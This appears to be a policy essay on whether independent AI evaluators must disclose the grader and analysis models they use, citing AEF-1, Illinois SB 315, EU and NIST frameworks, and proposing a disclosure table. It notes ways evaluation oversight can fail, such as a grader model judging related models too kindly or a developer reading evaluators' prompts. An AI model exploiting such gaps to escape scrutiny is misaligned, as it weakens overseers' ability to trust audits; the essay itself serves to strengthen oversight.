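None of the five conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum letter mentions the models an evaluator uses. Section 2.4 of AEF-1 requires disclosure of "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which is broad enough to cover these models if the evaluator considers its analysis model a conflict. SecureBio promises to disclose the frameworks, agent scaffolds, tools and other settings it used. A grader could count as a tool, but SecureBio's principles don't mention graders or require an evaluator to state who developed them.

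An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in July 2026. An auditor could meet all the usual tests of independence from a developer and still use the developer's model to read the logs.

The same could happen in Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets high-level expectations for outside evaluators' access. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a workshop report on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

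In the United States, NIST, the federal standards institute, has outlined a high-level standard for testing AI. NIST doesn't expect the draft to prescribe specific methods, so it is unlikely to specify which graders evaluators should use. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a further framework. NIST invited comments on it in August, including on testing activities the framework may not adequately address. Commenters could reasonably raise how evaluators choose and check grader models.

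### What a disclosure rule would list

Existing reporting templates have room for this information. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works, asks evaluators to describe six things: who they are, the scope of the evaluation, its methods, the resources they could access, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed it. A rule on models could add the following to such a template:

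| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Each model's developer and version, and any safety filters removed | Others may want to repeat the work, and a changed model may behave differently from the public one |
| Its relation to the models under investigation | It may share their errors or judge them too kindly |
| The tasks it did, and which findings rest on its reading alone | A wrong summary does more harm than a clumsy search |
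| Who supplied it, what it would have cost, and who could limit or withdraw it | The developer could slow or stop the work |
| Whether the developer could read the evaluator's prompts and results | The developer could learn what the evaluator suspects before the report is finished |
| How people checked it, on how large a random sample, and what errors they found | Overall agreement can hide leniency toward one model |
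| Whether an unrelated model repeated any of the work, and where the two disagreed | Disagreements show which findings depend on the choice of model |

The rule would need a threshold so that evaluators don't have to list minor tools such as spelling checkers. A reasonable threshold is whether the model affected what the evaluator concluded or which evidence its staff read. By that standard, evaluators would have to list a model that picked twenty interesting transcripts from a thousand, even if people then read all twenty.

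METR's report on the OpenAI incident already gives most of the information in the first four rows, although no rule specifically requires it. The sixth row would take the most time. If about 10% of an analysis agent's summaries were seriously wrong, people would have to check about 140 random ones to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. At half an hour each, this would take 70 hours, or about half the time that three investigators have in six eight-hour days. A regulator that requires this check would also have to ensure that evaluators get enough time on the premises to do it.
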